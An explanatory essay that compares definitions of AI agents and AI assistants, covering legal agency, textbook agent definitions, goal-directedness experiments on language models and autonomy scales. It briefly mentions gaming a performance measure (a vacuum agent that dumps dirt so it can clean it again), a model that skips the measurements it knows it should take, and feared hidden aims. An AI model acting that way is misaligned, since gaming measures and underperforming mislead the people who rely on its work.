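# How advanced AI assistants differ from AI agents

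## The two meanings of "agent" and the systems in question

An AI agent is an artificial system that can perceive and act on its environment autonomously and in pursuit of goals. Its environment is whatever it receives inputs from and can change through its outputs. An advanced AI assistant is a system that runs on a large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, and helps a user through conversation. The leading definitions differ on whether an assistant must also be an agent. Everyday usage doesn't settle the question, because people often use "AI assistant", "chatbot" and "AI agent" interchangeably, as Smakman (2024) points out in *AI assistants*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

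Two products show the difficulty. The first is a chat companion, such as Replika or Chai. In its plainest form, it only replies to the user's messages and doesn't book or buy anything. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a "companion chatbot" as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

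The other product trades shares and does not converse with people. The Handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer algorithm determines whether to place an order, or details such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to an exchange. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that many kept an inventory describing each algorithm's objective.

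A stranger would call both products "AI", but would probably call the trading program the agent, because it does things in the world, and the companion the assistant, because it converses with a person and serves that person's wants. Published sources classify companions in different ways, however. Smakman counts companionship among the purposes for which developers build AI assistants. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes digital companions, such as Replika, in a list of forms that AI agents could take, and lists advanced AI assistants separately. California's legislators excluded from their definition any bot that serves only for customer service or productivity. They also excluded voice-activated assistants in stand-alone speakers, so long as the speaker neither sustains a relationship nor tends to stir the user's emotions. Some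 of this inconsistency comes from the word "agent" itself.

### Acting, and acting for someone

In one ordinary meaning, an agent is something that acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry starts from "a being with the capacity to act". The broadest use of the word covers anything that causes a change in something else, such as a bleaching agent, while the narrowest covers only beings that act intentionally. On the standard philosophical theory, beings act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do. For example, a person reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe the cup contains some. Simple organisms may fall in between, acting in some real sense without any mental representation of their surroundings. AI researchers mostly use the word in this middle sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an AI agent to have human-like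 mental states. Their example is a robot that crosses a room without human-like beliefs about the room.

In the other meaning, an agent is someone who acts for another person, whom lawyers call the principal. Under the standard American definition, which DeMott sets out in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the principal must want the agent to represent them and keep the right to direct the work, and the agent must accept those terms. DeMott describes a lawsuit over a defamatory message on a website, in which the plaintiff sued both the site's operator and its commercial sponsor. The sponsor had paid the operator $8,000 and presumably hoped to gain from it, but the judges agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent, because the sponsor had no right to decide what the operator published.

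The *Investor Bulletin* on trade confirmations from the SEC, the American securities regulator, gives the example of an order for 100 shares. If the broker buys the shares from a third party through an exchange, it acts as the customer's agent and probably charges a commission. If it sells the customer shares from its own inventory, it acts as a principal, for its own account, and earns a mark-up on the price. The broker acts in both cases, and the customer gets the same 100 shares, but the broker represents the customer only in the first case.

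The acting sense describes a thing by itself, while the representing sense requires someone for whom the agent acts. The trading program is an agent only in the acting sense. According to the FCA, firms of the type it reviewed earn most of their revenue from dealing as principal, so the program's orders need not be on behalf of a client. The program is not the firm's agent in law either. DeMott explains that a computer program cannot be an agent at common law because it is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American statutes on electronic commerce still call such programs "electronic agents", but the official commentary on one of these statutes describes the program as a machine and a tool.

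An agent that represents someone without itself acting is harder to find, since representing someone normally involves doing something. A brokerage company comes closest. Agency law treats corporations as persons, so the company can be the customer's agent whether or not the company itself, as distinct from its staff and computers, perceives or wants anything. Anyone who thinks that only individuals really act would call it an agent only in the representing sense. That view is contestable, and philosophers writing on group agency have explored how corporate boards and other collectives can act as agents.

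Product language mixes the two meanings. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an industry definition of agents as autonomous software that can "pursue goals with creativity and flexibility" and does so "for you". Pursuing goals fits the acting sense, and "for you" fits the representing one. The standard sales example also combines them, with older software suggesting an itinerary for the school holidays and an agent booking the day camps and zoo trips on the parent's behalf. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, warn that the shared word hides a difference. Computer scientists think of agents as tools that augment what people can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares the two fields in more detail. Both have worked on incomplete instructions and on keeping an agent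 to what its programmer or principal wants, but computer science has had much less to offer on loyalty or on third parties who deal with the agent.

Companies seem to use "for you" to mean that the user hands over a task and the software chooses the steps within the limits of that task. This is weaker than legal representation, for which no software qualifies. If the phrase meant only that the user benefits, it would distinguish nothing, since even a pocket calculator benefits its user. The meaning companies seem to intend does separate some products from others. The holiday-booking software acts for its user in this sense, but a companion that only talks does not obviously do so.

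### How the systems work

The companion and the holiday-booking software can run on the same kind of model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes a foundation model as a generalist model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A large language model is a foundation model for language. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next word of a document, for example that "door" is more likely than "chair" after "Someone opened the". Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next word. The trained model outputs a probability for each possible next word. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

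That procedure does not make a model helpful, so developers take further steps. The simplest is prompting, which means putting instructions into the text that the model continues. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those ratings. They then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

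A chatbot is any program that holds a conversation, whatever technology it uses. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA was a chatbot in the 1960s, and Desai and Riedl note that many chatbots still work by matching keywords and filling in templates. The chat companions discussed here are chatbots that run on language models.

By itself, a language model only produces text, but with tools, that text can trigger actions. The model writes a request in an agreed format, say to look up Thursday in a calendar, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. The request often goes through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to call another. Tools range from calculators to robots. Gabriel and colleagues describe PaLM-E, a system in which a language model's outputs feed low-level robot controllers so that the robot can find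 objects in a kitchen.

Memory across sessions has to be added separately, because a language model works on a limited stretch of text, its context window, and a new conversation otherwise starts with nothing from the last one. Smakman attributes the better memory of newer assistants to longer context windows, which hold more of a user's history. Developers can also store notes outside the model and insert the relevant ones when the user returns. Both kinds of memory allow personalisation, in which the system adapts to a particular user, but neither gives it new ways to affect the world outside the conversation, such as booking a table.

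To book a table, a model has to work in a loop, acting, reading the result and using it to choose the next action. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, a user asks for a restaurant that evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, location and timing, and may check the user's calendar for conflicts. It then searches the web, offers the user some options, and fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website. If the first restaurant turned out to be full, a system running such a loop could try another, while a system that gives a single answer would already have stopped.

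The loop does not depend on language. A trading program can read prices, place an order, check whether anyone has taken it, and amend or cancel it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from trial and feedback, had formalised a similar cycle by the 1990s, with a numerical reward after each action. Conversation also follows a similar pattern, which makes "agent" harder to define. The companion replies, the user reacts, and the next reply takes the reaction into account. A definition of "agent" therefore has to specify whether a reply is an action and whether the person reading it is part of an environment.

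### Conditions and categories

Definitions usually state conditions for belonging to a category. A necessary condition is one that every member meets, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of an elephant: if being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. A single condition can be both necessary and sufficient. By tradition, Cockneys are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

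A full definition normally lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so it can fail in two ways. It can include a condition that isn't necessary. For example, if the trading program is an agent, then an AI agent doesn't have to converse. A definition can also list conditions that aren't sufficient. Conversing fluently isn't enough to make something an assistant, because a fraudster's chatbot converses fluently with its victims without assisting them.

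How much such a counterexample proves depends on what the definition is for. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish conceptual analysis, which tries to capture a concept that people already have, from conceptual engineering, which builds a precise concept for a purpose. For example, analysis suits the everyday idea of chance, while mathematicians engineered the concept of a probability measure. A counterexample from ordinary speech can refute an analysis, but it shows only that an engineered concept differs from the ordinary one, which leaves open whether the new concept is useful. A term as new and loosely used as "AI assistant" may have no single settled concept to analyse.

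If the two terms were synonyms, the categories would contain the same systems. Otherwise, the categories could relate in four main ways.

| Relation | What it would mean here | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One inside the other | Every assistant is an agent, but some agents are not assistants (or the reverse) | An assistant that is not an agent (or the reverse) |
| Partial overlap | Some systems are both, some are only agents, some are only assistants | Finding that one of these three groups must be empty |
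| No overlap | Nothing is both | A single system that is both |
| Difference of degree | Both have the same properties, one to a greater extent | A condition for one category that no amount of the shared properties can supply |

Unlike the other relations, a difference of degree replaces boundaries with a scale. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation in six levels, starting from none, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt this approach to the autonomy of AI agents in general. If "assistant" and "agent" were ranges on one such scale, as "warm" and "hot" are for temperature, classifying a borderline case would require choosing a threshold rather than looking for a missing condition. But the two terms may not share a scale, because closeness to a user and independence in action can vary separately. The companion converses with its user and does little else, while the trading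 program acts with hardly any supervision and does not converse at all.

The restaurant-booking system looks like both an agent and an assistant, which is evidence against "no overlap" in the table. The trading program looks like an agent but not an assistant, which suggests that not all agents are assistants. The choice between the table's first two rows then depends on the companion. If it is an assistant but not an agent, the categories only partly overlap. If its replies make it an agent, or if providing company alone does not count as assistance, every assistant may still be an agent.

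## What makes a system an agent: perceiving, acting and pursuing goals

### The textbook definition

Many AI students first meet the word "agent" in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and a person's effectors include hands and mouth. A robot has cameras and motors, and a program takes in and puts out strings of bits. The fourth edition (2020) replaces "effectors" with "actuators" but otherwise leaves the sentence unchanged. The lecture notes *Agents* reproduce this newer version.

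A percept is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment. Russell and Norvig assume that an agent's behaviour depends only on the percepts it has had so far, so a table listing an action for every possible sequence of percepts would describe the agent completely. Roli's slides *Intelligent agents*, a version of the book's own slides, write this table as a function f : P∗ → A, where P is the set of possible percepts, P∗ is the set of all percept sequences, and A is the set of possible actions.

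Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. In between, it leaves the heater as it is, so the heater doesn't constantly switch on and off. The room starts cold, and the thermostat takes three readings.

| Readings so far (the input to f) | What the rule prescribes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | Below 19.5 °C, so switch on | Heater on |
| 19 °C, 20 °C | In between, so leave as it is | Heater on |
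| 19 °C, 20 °C, 21 °C | Above 20.5 °C, so switch off | Heater off |

If the room then cools back to 20 °C, the heater stays off, even though it stayed on at the same reading earlier. This is why f takes the whole history of percepts as input, not just the latest one.

The agent function describes only which action follows which history, so two systems that work entirely differently inside can have the same function. The program that produces the actions can also be much smaller than a table listing every history and its action. For chess, Russell and Norvig put the full table at about 35 to the power of 100 entries. This thermostat only has to keep track of whether the heater is on, and a calculator computes square roots with a few lines of code instead of storing a list of answers.

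Russell and Norvig define what an agent is for with a performance measure, a standard of success that outside observers choose. For the thermostat, it might be the number of hours a day that the room spends within one degree of 20 °C, minus a penalty for fuel. Observers need to choose the measure carefully, because a vacuum-cleaning agent that earns credit for each load of dirt it removes can score well by bringing dirt in every morning and cleaning it up again. A rational agent takes whichever action has the best expected score, given its percepts and built-in knowledge, but an agent doesn't have to be rational. A thermostat with its wires crossed would score badly but would still be an agent, because it would have a sensor, an effector and an agent function. The goal also doesn't have to be stored inside the system.

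The thermostat meets this definition because it has a thermometer and a switch, and the definition sets no minimum complexity. Roli's slides list thermostats alongside humans and robots. The square-root function on a calculator also qualifies, with keystrokes as its percepts and a displayed number as its action. Russell and Norvig even count a clock as a degenerate agent, one that perceives nothing. They accept these cases because they see the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization".

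That attitude suits a book about designing good agents, but it doesn't help much with classifying products, because the trading program, the restaurant-booking system and the chat companion all count as agents. One of the chapter's examples is an English tutor that acts by printing exercises and corrections, so Russell and Norvig treat producing text as acting, which not everyone accepts.

### Stricter definitions

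Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that the textbook definition depends entirely on what "environment", "sensing" and "acting" mean. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if taking input is sensing and giving output is acting, then every program is an agent. They wanted a definition that would separate the two, and they settled on these conditions for an autonomous agent:

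- It is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on.
- It does so over time.
- It pursues its own agenda.
- Its actions affect what it senses later.

Their example of a mere program is payroll software. It reads the hours people worked and prints their pay, but what it prints doesn't normally change what it will read next month. It also runs once and then stops until someone calls it again, so it fails the "over time" condition as well. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons. One that watched a person type and corrected errors on the fly might pass, so whether a spell checker is an agent depends on more than its task. It also depends on the setting, since a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a room without light.

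Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, a thermostat counts as an agent, and so does a bacterium. They admit that the thermostat is an odd result and accept it as a risk of stating any definition. The thermostat qualifies because the heater warms the air that the thermometer then measures, and because an agenda counts as an agent's "own" even if a designer put it there.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in a survey also called *Intelligent Agents*, set a stricter standard that requires four properties. Autonomy means operating without direct intervention and having some control over one's actions and internal state. Social ability means interacting with other agents, possibly including people, through some kind of communication language. Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding promptly to changes. Pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of goals rather than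 only responding to events.

The pro-activeness condition excludes the thermostat, which only responds to temperature. Social ability would exclude it too. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, a later survey with similar conditions, excludes a program that displays an icon when new email arrives. According to the survey, such a program is autonomous and has an environment but isn't capable of flexible action.

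The following table compares the definitions. Russell and Norvig's book and its slides classify the square-root function and the thermostat, and Franklin and Graesser classify the payroll program and the thermostat. The other classifications come from applying the definitions' conditions as written.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings |
|---|---|---|---|
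| Square-root function | Agent | Not an agent: the answer doesn't affect later input | Not an agent: takes no initiative |
| Payroll program | Agent, if any input counts as sensing | Not an agent: no effect on later input, and runs once | Not an agent: takes no initiative |
| Thermostat | Agent | Agent | Not an agent: takes no initiative and doesn't communicate |
| Trading program | Agent | Agent | Unclear: depends on whether sending orders to an exchange is communication |
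| Restaurant-booking system | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Social ability is the only condition in the three definitions that resembles something people expect of an assistant, but a system can meet it by communicating only with other software. Franklin and Graesser treat communication, like learning and personality, as an optional property that marks out a subclass of agents. That seems the better choice for a general definition, because requiring communication would exclude a robot that explored a cave alone and found its own way out.

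### Having a goal

The stricter definitions mention an agenda or goal-directed behaviour without explaining how to tell whether a system has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an answer that AI researchers still build on. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. The design stance uses what a thing is built to do, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips.

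Dennett's third strategy, the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants given those beliefs. A chess player can predict that a computer will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Similarly, if the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 °C and wants 20 °C, the observer predicts that it will switch on the heater, and it does. Dennett concludes that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in plenty of detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that nothing more is required for it to have beliefs.

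The strategy works for too many things. Dennett applies it to clams and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also quotes an electrician who explained that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing to the design stance, since a person who knows the switching rule can already predict everything the thermostat will do.

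Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a repair that he calls the unity condition. Talk of wants and beliefs is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, so there is no reason to think the creature wants food. But if an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, "it was after food" describes a pattern that no list of its stimuli and movements would reveal.

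The thermostat has no wants under this condition, because a single rule about temperature covers everything it does. The restaurant-booking system meets the condition better, because searching the web, checking a calendar, filling in a form and trying a second restaurant have little in common as operations except that each helps to get the user a table. Bennett treats having wants as a matter of degree and places thermostats below the lowest point on the scale.

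*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of goal-directedness based on the intentional stance. It starts with a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. For every level of success that a system could attain, it finds the most random behaviour that would attain it. These behaviours serve as models of something pursuing that goal, with skill ranging from hopeless to expert. The system's goal-directedness is the accuracy of whichever model predicts it best. The weaker models are included because a clumsy system can still be trying to do something. The paper informally describes the measure as reflecting how unlikely it is that the system does well at the goal by accident.

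### Would it change its behaviour?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, the rock is ideal for stopping water, but it is not an agent because it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

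One example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

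Now suppose an experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction, with only a 0.25 chance of going where it meant to. The mouse now has a 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right, and a 0.70 chance if it chooses left. Given enough trials to learn about the new floor, it should switch to choosing left. Moving the cheese to the left-hand square on most trials instead should have the same effect. If the mouse's rule changes in these ways, its choice is a decision it makes in order to get the cheese.

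Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that changes one causal relationship at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which relationships change in response. A variable counts as a decision if its rule shifts in response to changes downstream, and the algorithm also identifies the outcome that the decision serves. In a system where one thing merely causes another, no rule shifts and the algorithm finds no agents.

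The paper applies the test to the thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Russell and Norvig similarly wrote that when a clock's maker foresees that its owner will fly to Australia and builds in the time change, the intelligence seems to belong to the designer.

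This explains why people disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal. Goal-directed behaviour is supposed to adjust when circumstances change. A thermostat runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window, but it fails to adjust if someone changes what the heater does. Dennett thinks the first kind of adjustment is enough for a modest sort of belief and desire, while Kenton and colleagues require the second.

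In reinforcement learning, developers usually freeze the learned policy when training ends. Kenton and colleagues hold that, under the causal test, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not, because it can't adapt to new effects of its actions. By the same reasoning, a trading program with fixed rules would fail the test by itself, although it meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions, while one that keeps retraining on fresh prices could pass.

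Language models are harder to classify. A deployed model's parameters may be frozen too, but people can tell it in words that the world has changed. If the user of the restaurant-booking system writes that the website's "confirm" button now cancels bookings, the system may well stop pressing it. One could call this a new policy or the same policy with a new input. Kenton and colleagues concede that how a variable is classified depends on which other variables the modeller includes, and the answer here would too. The test is therefore less objective than it first appears, but it requires the modeller to specify exactly where the system ends and what might change around it.

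### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, researchers can try to measure it. A low success rate is not enough, because a system can fail for lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as follows:

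goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (full-capability performance − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, however limited, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. For instance, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, the score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

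The experiment used a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so it made sense to measure each block several times before building. To find out what a model could do, the researchers first gave it the measuring job alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model had to work out the best division and build it while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and snippets of Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.

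The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

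The scores did not simply track ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower in isolation but did no better than other models when it also had to plan, which lowered its score. The models also ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each one. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, an aim that would compete with careful measuring. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are no guide to current systems.

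A high score doesn't show that a system is much of an agent, either. The formula compares a system only with its own abilities, so a thermostat would presumably score close to 1 because it has no unused capability.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, had to find its way to a goal square in 300 grids with varying numbers of walls. It could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. On the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

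The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who took the intentional stance and treated the model as wanting only to reach the goal square would predict most of its moves, but not its tendency to go for useless keys.

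Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a blurry map, with the goal and the model's own position in roughly the right places. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct if the map had been accurate. This suggests that many of the errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

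The evidence that the model uses this map to choose its moves is weaker. The real grid accounted for its moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did, at about 87% on average. When the researchers altered the internal activity to shift the goal or the model's position, its moves changed only if they intervened in all of its layers at once. They accept that they have not established a causal link. They also never changed what a move does, for instance by making "up" mean "down", which is the kind of change the causal test requires.

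Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither observing behaviour nor probing a system's internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument, as Arghal and colleagues summarise it, is that behavioural methods fail when goals are vague or several agents interact. Both experiments avoid much of this problem by stating the goal in the prompt and measuring how well the model pursues it. The objection is stronger when nobody knows the goal in advance, as with the hidden aims some people fear in AI systems.

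### Agency without beliefs or intentions

None of these definitions requires consciousness or human-like intentions. An agent function is defined only by percepts and actions, so a lookup table could have one. Russell and Norvig also decline to judge success by the agent's own opinion of its performance, because some agents couldn't give one and others would deceive themselves. A bacterium meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions. Wooldridge and Jennings call their four properties a weak notion of agency and contrast it with a stronger one that does use mental terms. The causal test concerns only how behaviour would change. Only Dennett's account involves beliefs, and he treats them as a pattern that makes behaviour predictable.

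This restraint is practical, because engineers can check whether a system has sensors, whether its outputs change its later inputs and how it responds to a change in the world, but have no agreed way to check whether it is conscious.

Many philosophers use a stricter definition. Following the standard theory of action, they reserve the word "agent" for beings that can act intentionally. Such beings can also do things they didn't intend. In Donald Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because it was the same action as flipping the switch, which he did intentionally. When a thermostat closes a switch, the event isn't intentional under any description, unless one accepts that thermostats have beliefs in Dennett's modest sense. A defender of the standard theory would say that the thermostat doesn't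 act and that things merely happen in it.

This is a serious reason to deny that thermostats are agents, but it doesn't settle much about AI systems, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an intention. If Dennett is right, a chess computer already has beliefs and desires. Bennett would look for varied behaviour that only a goal could unify, which the restaurant-booking system may well show. If intentions must be inner states that produce behaviour, the relevant evidence is the kind that Arghal and colleagues sought, which is so far incomplete. Someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness would probably deny that any of these systems has intentions. If intention were part of the definition of an AI agent, we would have to resolve that dispute before classifying even the restaurant-booking system, whereas it is easy to check whether the system tries another restaurant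 when the first one is full.

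## Autonomy and degrees of agency

A system can pursue a goal and still need a person to approve every action. Most definitions of an AI agent therefore add that it acts autonomously. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as common to all seven of the computer-science definitions they compare, although Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't use the word. "Autonomy" has several meanings, and a system can be autonomous in one sense but not in others.

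### Four meanings of autonomy

For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. A clock with a built-in time change for Australia has no autonomy in this sense, because it never checks where it is. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, is at the other extreme. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) recount the developers' argument that AlphaZero got better as they removed human input.

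Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to act without external direction or control. A system with this capacity works out a sequence of actions and carries it out without anyone guiding each step. A trading program with fixed rules has plenty of this autonomy because it places orders without anyone approving them, but it has little independence from its designer because programmers wrote every rule it follows. Conversely, a chess program could learn everything from its own games and still need a person to confirm each move.

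Bounded autonomy is the freedom to choose the means to a goal that a user has set. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action. The passenger names a destination, and the car chooses how to get there and makes split-second decisions to avoid accidents.

Some authors use "autonomy" for the capacity to set one's own goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this autonomy in ends and contrasts it with autonomy in means, the capacity to choose how to pursue a goal. People have both. A self-driving taxi with autonomy in ends might choose a goal other than carrying passengers.

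The phrase "fully autonomous" is especially confusing because authors use it for different kinds of autonomy. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework*, reserve it for systems that produce themselves, which so far means living things. They describe agents built on language models as often only semi-autonomous. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead applies the phrase to systems that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people set in advance. Such a system has great freedom in how it pursues a goal, but a user could still set the goal. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, "full autonomy" means that a system performs all its tasks without oversight, whether or not it chooses its own goals.

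The definition of an AI agent needs to require only that a system can act without step-by-step direction. If it also required independence from the designer, a trading program that had learned its rules could count as an agent while another that placed identical orders did not, because programmers had written its rules. Requiring self-chosen goals would exclude nearly every current product because, as Chai and Railton point out, the people who operate AI systems mostly specify their goals. Bounded autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, but an agent doesn't need a user. For example, a robot exploring a cave alone may have received its goal from its builders years earlier.

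### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of agency and grade each from 0 to 5. The others are goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. The table below paraphrases the levels for three of the dimensions. The "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group but sometimes another AI system.

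| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task automatically, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
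| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that draw on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works across most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague objectives | Does the full range of human cognitive tasks |

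Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the capacity to set one's own goals at the top of their goal-complexity scale, not under autonomy. In their examples, turning off a light is a simple goal, while finding a life partner or choosing the right interest rate for a country is a complex one. Rough ways to measure goal complexity include counting the steps a task requires and looking at how much effort people need for the tasks a system can complete.

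A system's efficacy grade depends on how much it can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. Impact ranges from observation only through constrained and intermediate to comprehensive. The environments, from lowest to highest, are simulated, such as a board game on a computer; mediated, where the system affects the real world only through people who interpret its outputs or act on them; and physical. A system that only observes scores 0 in any environment. Constrained impact in a simulated environment scores 1, and each step up in impact or environment adds 1, so comprehensive impact in a physical environment scores 5.

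Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems, which they describe as agents or "proto-agents". The four include AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays Go, and Waymo, which runs driverless cars.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
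| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for efficacy. Its environment was mediated, because it couldn't act online or touch the physical world without a person's help, but its replies could influence what people thought and decided. In a mediated environment, a score of 2 means constrained impact and a score of 3 means intermediate impact. Impact is constrained when a system has few actions available or its actions have only small, local effects. The same impact would have scored 1 inside a simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked mainly through people, but it scores 3 because it could change some things more directly, for instance by sending commands to other software.

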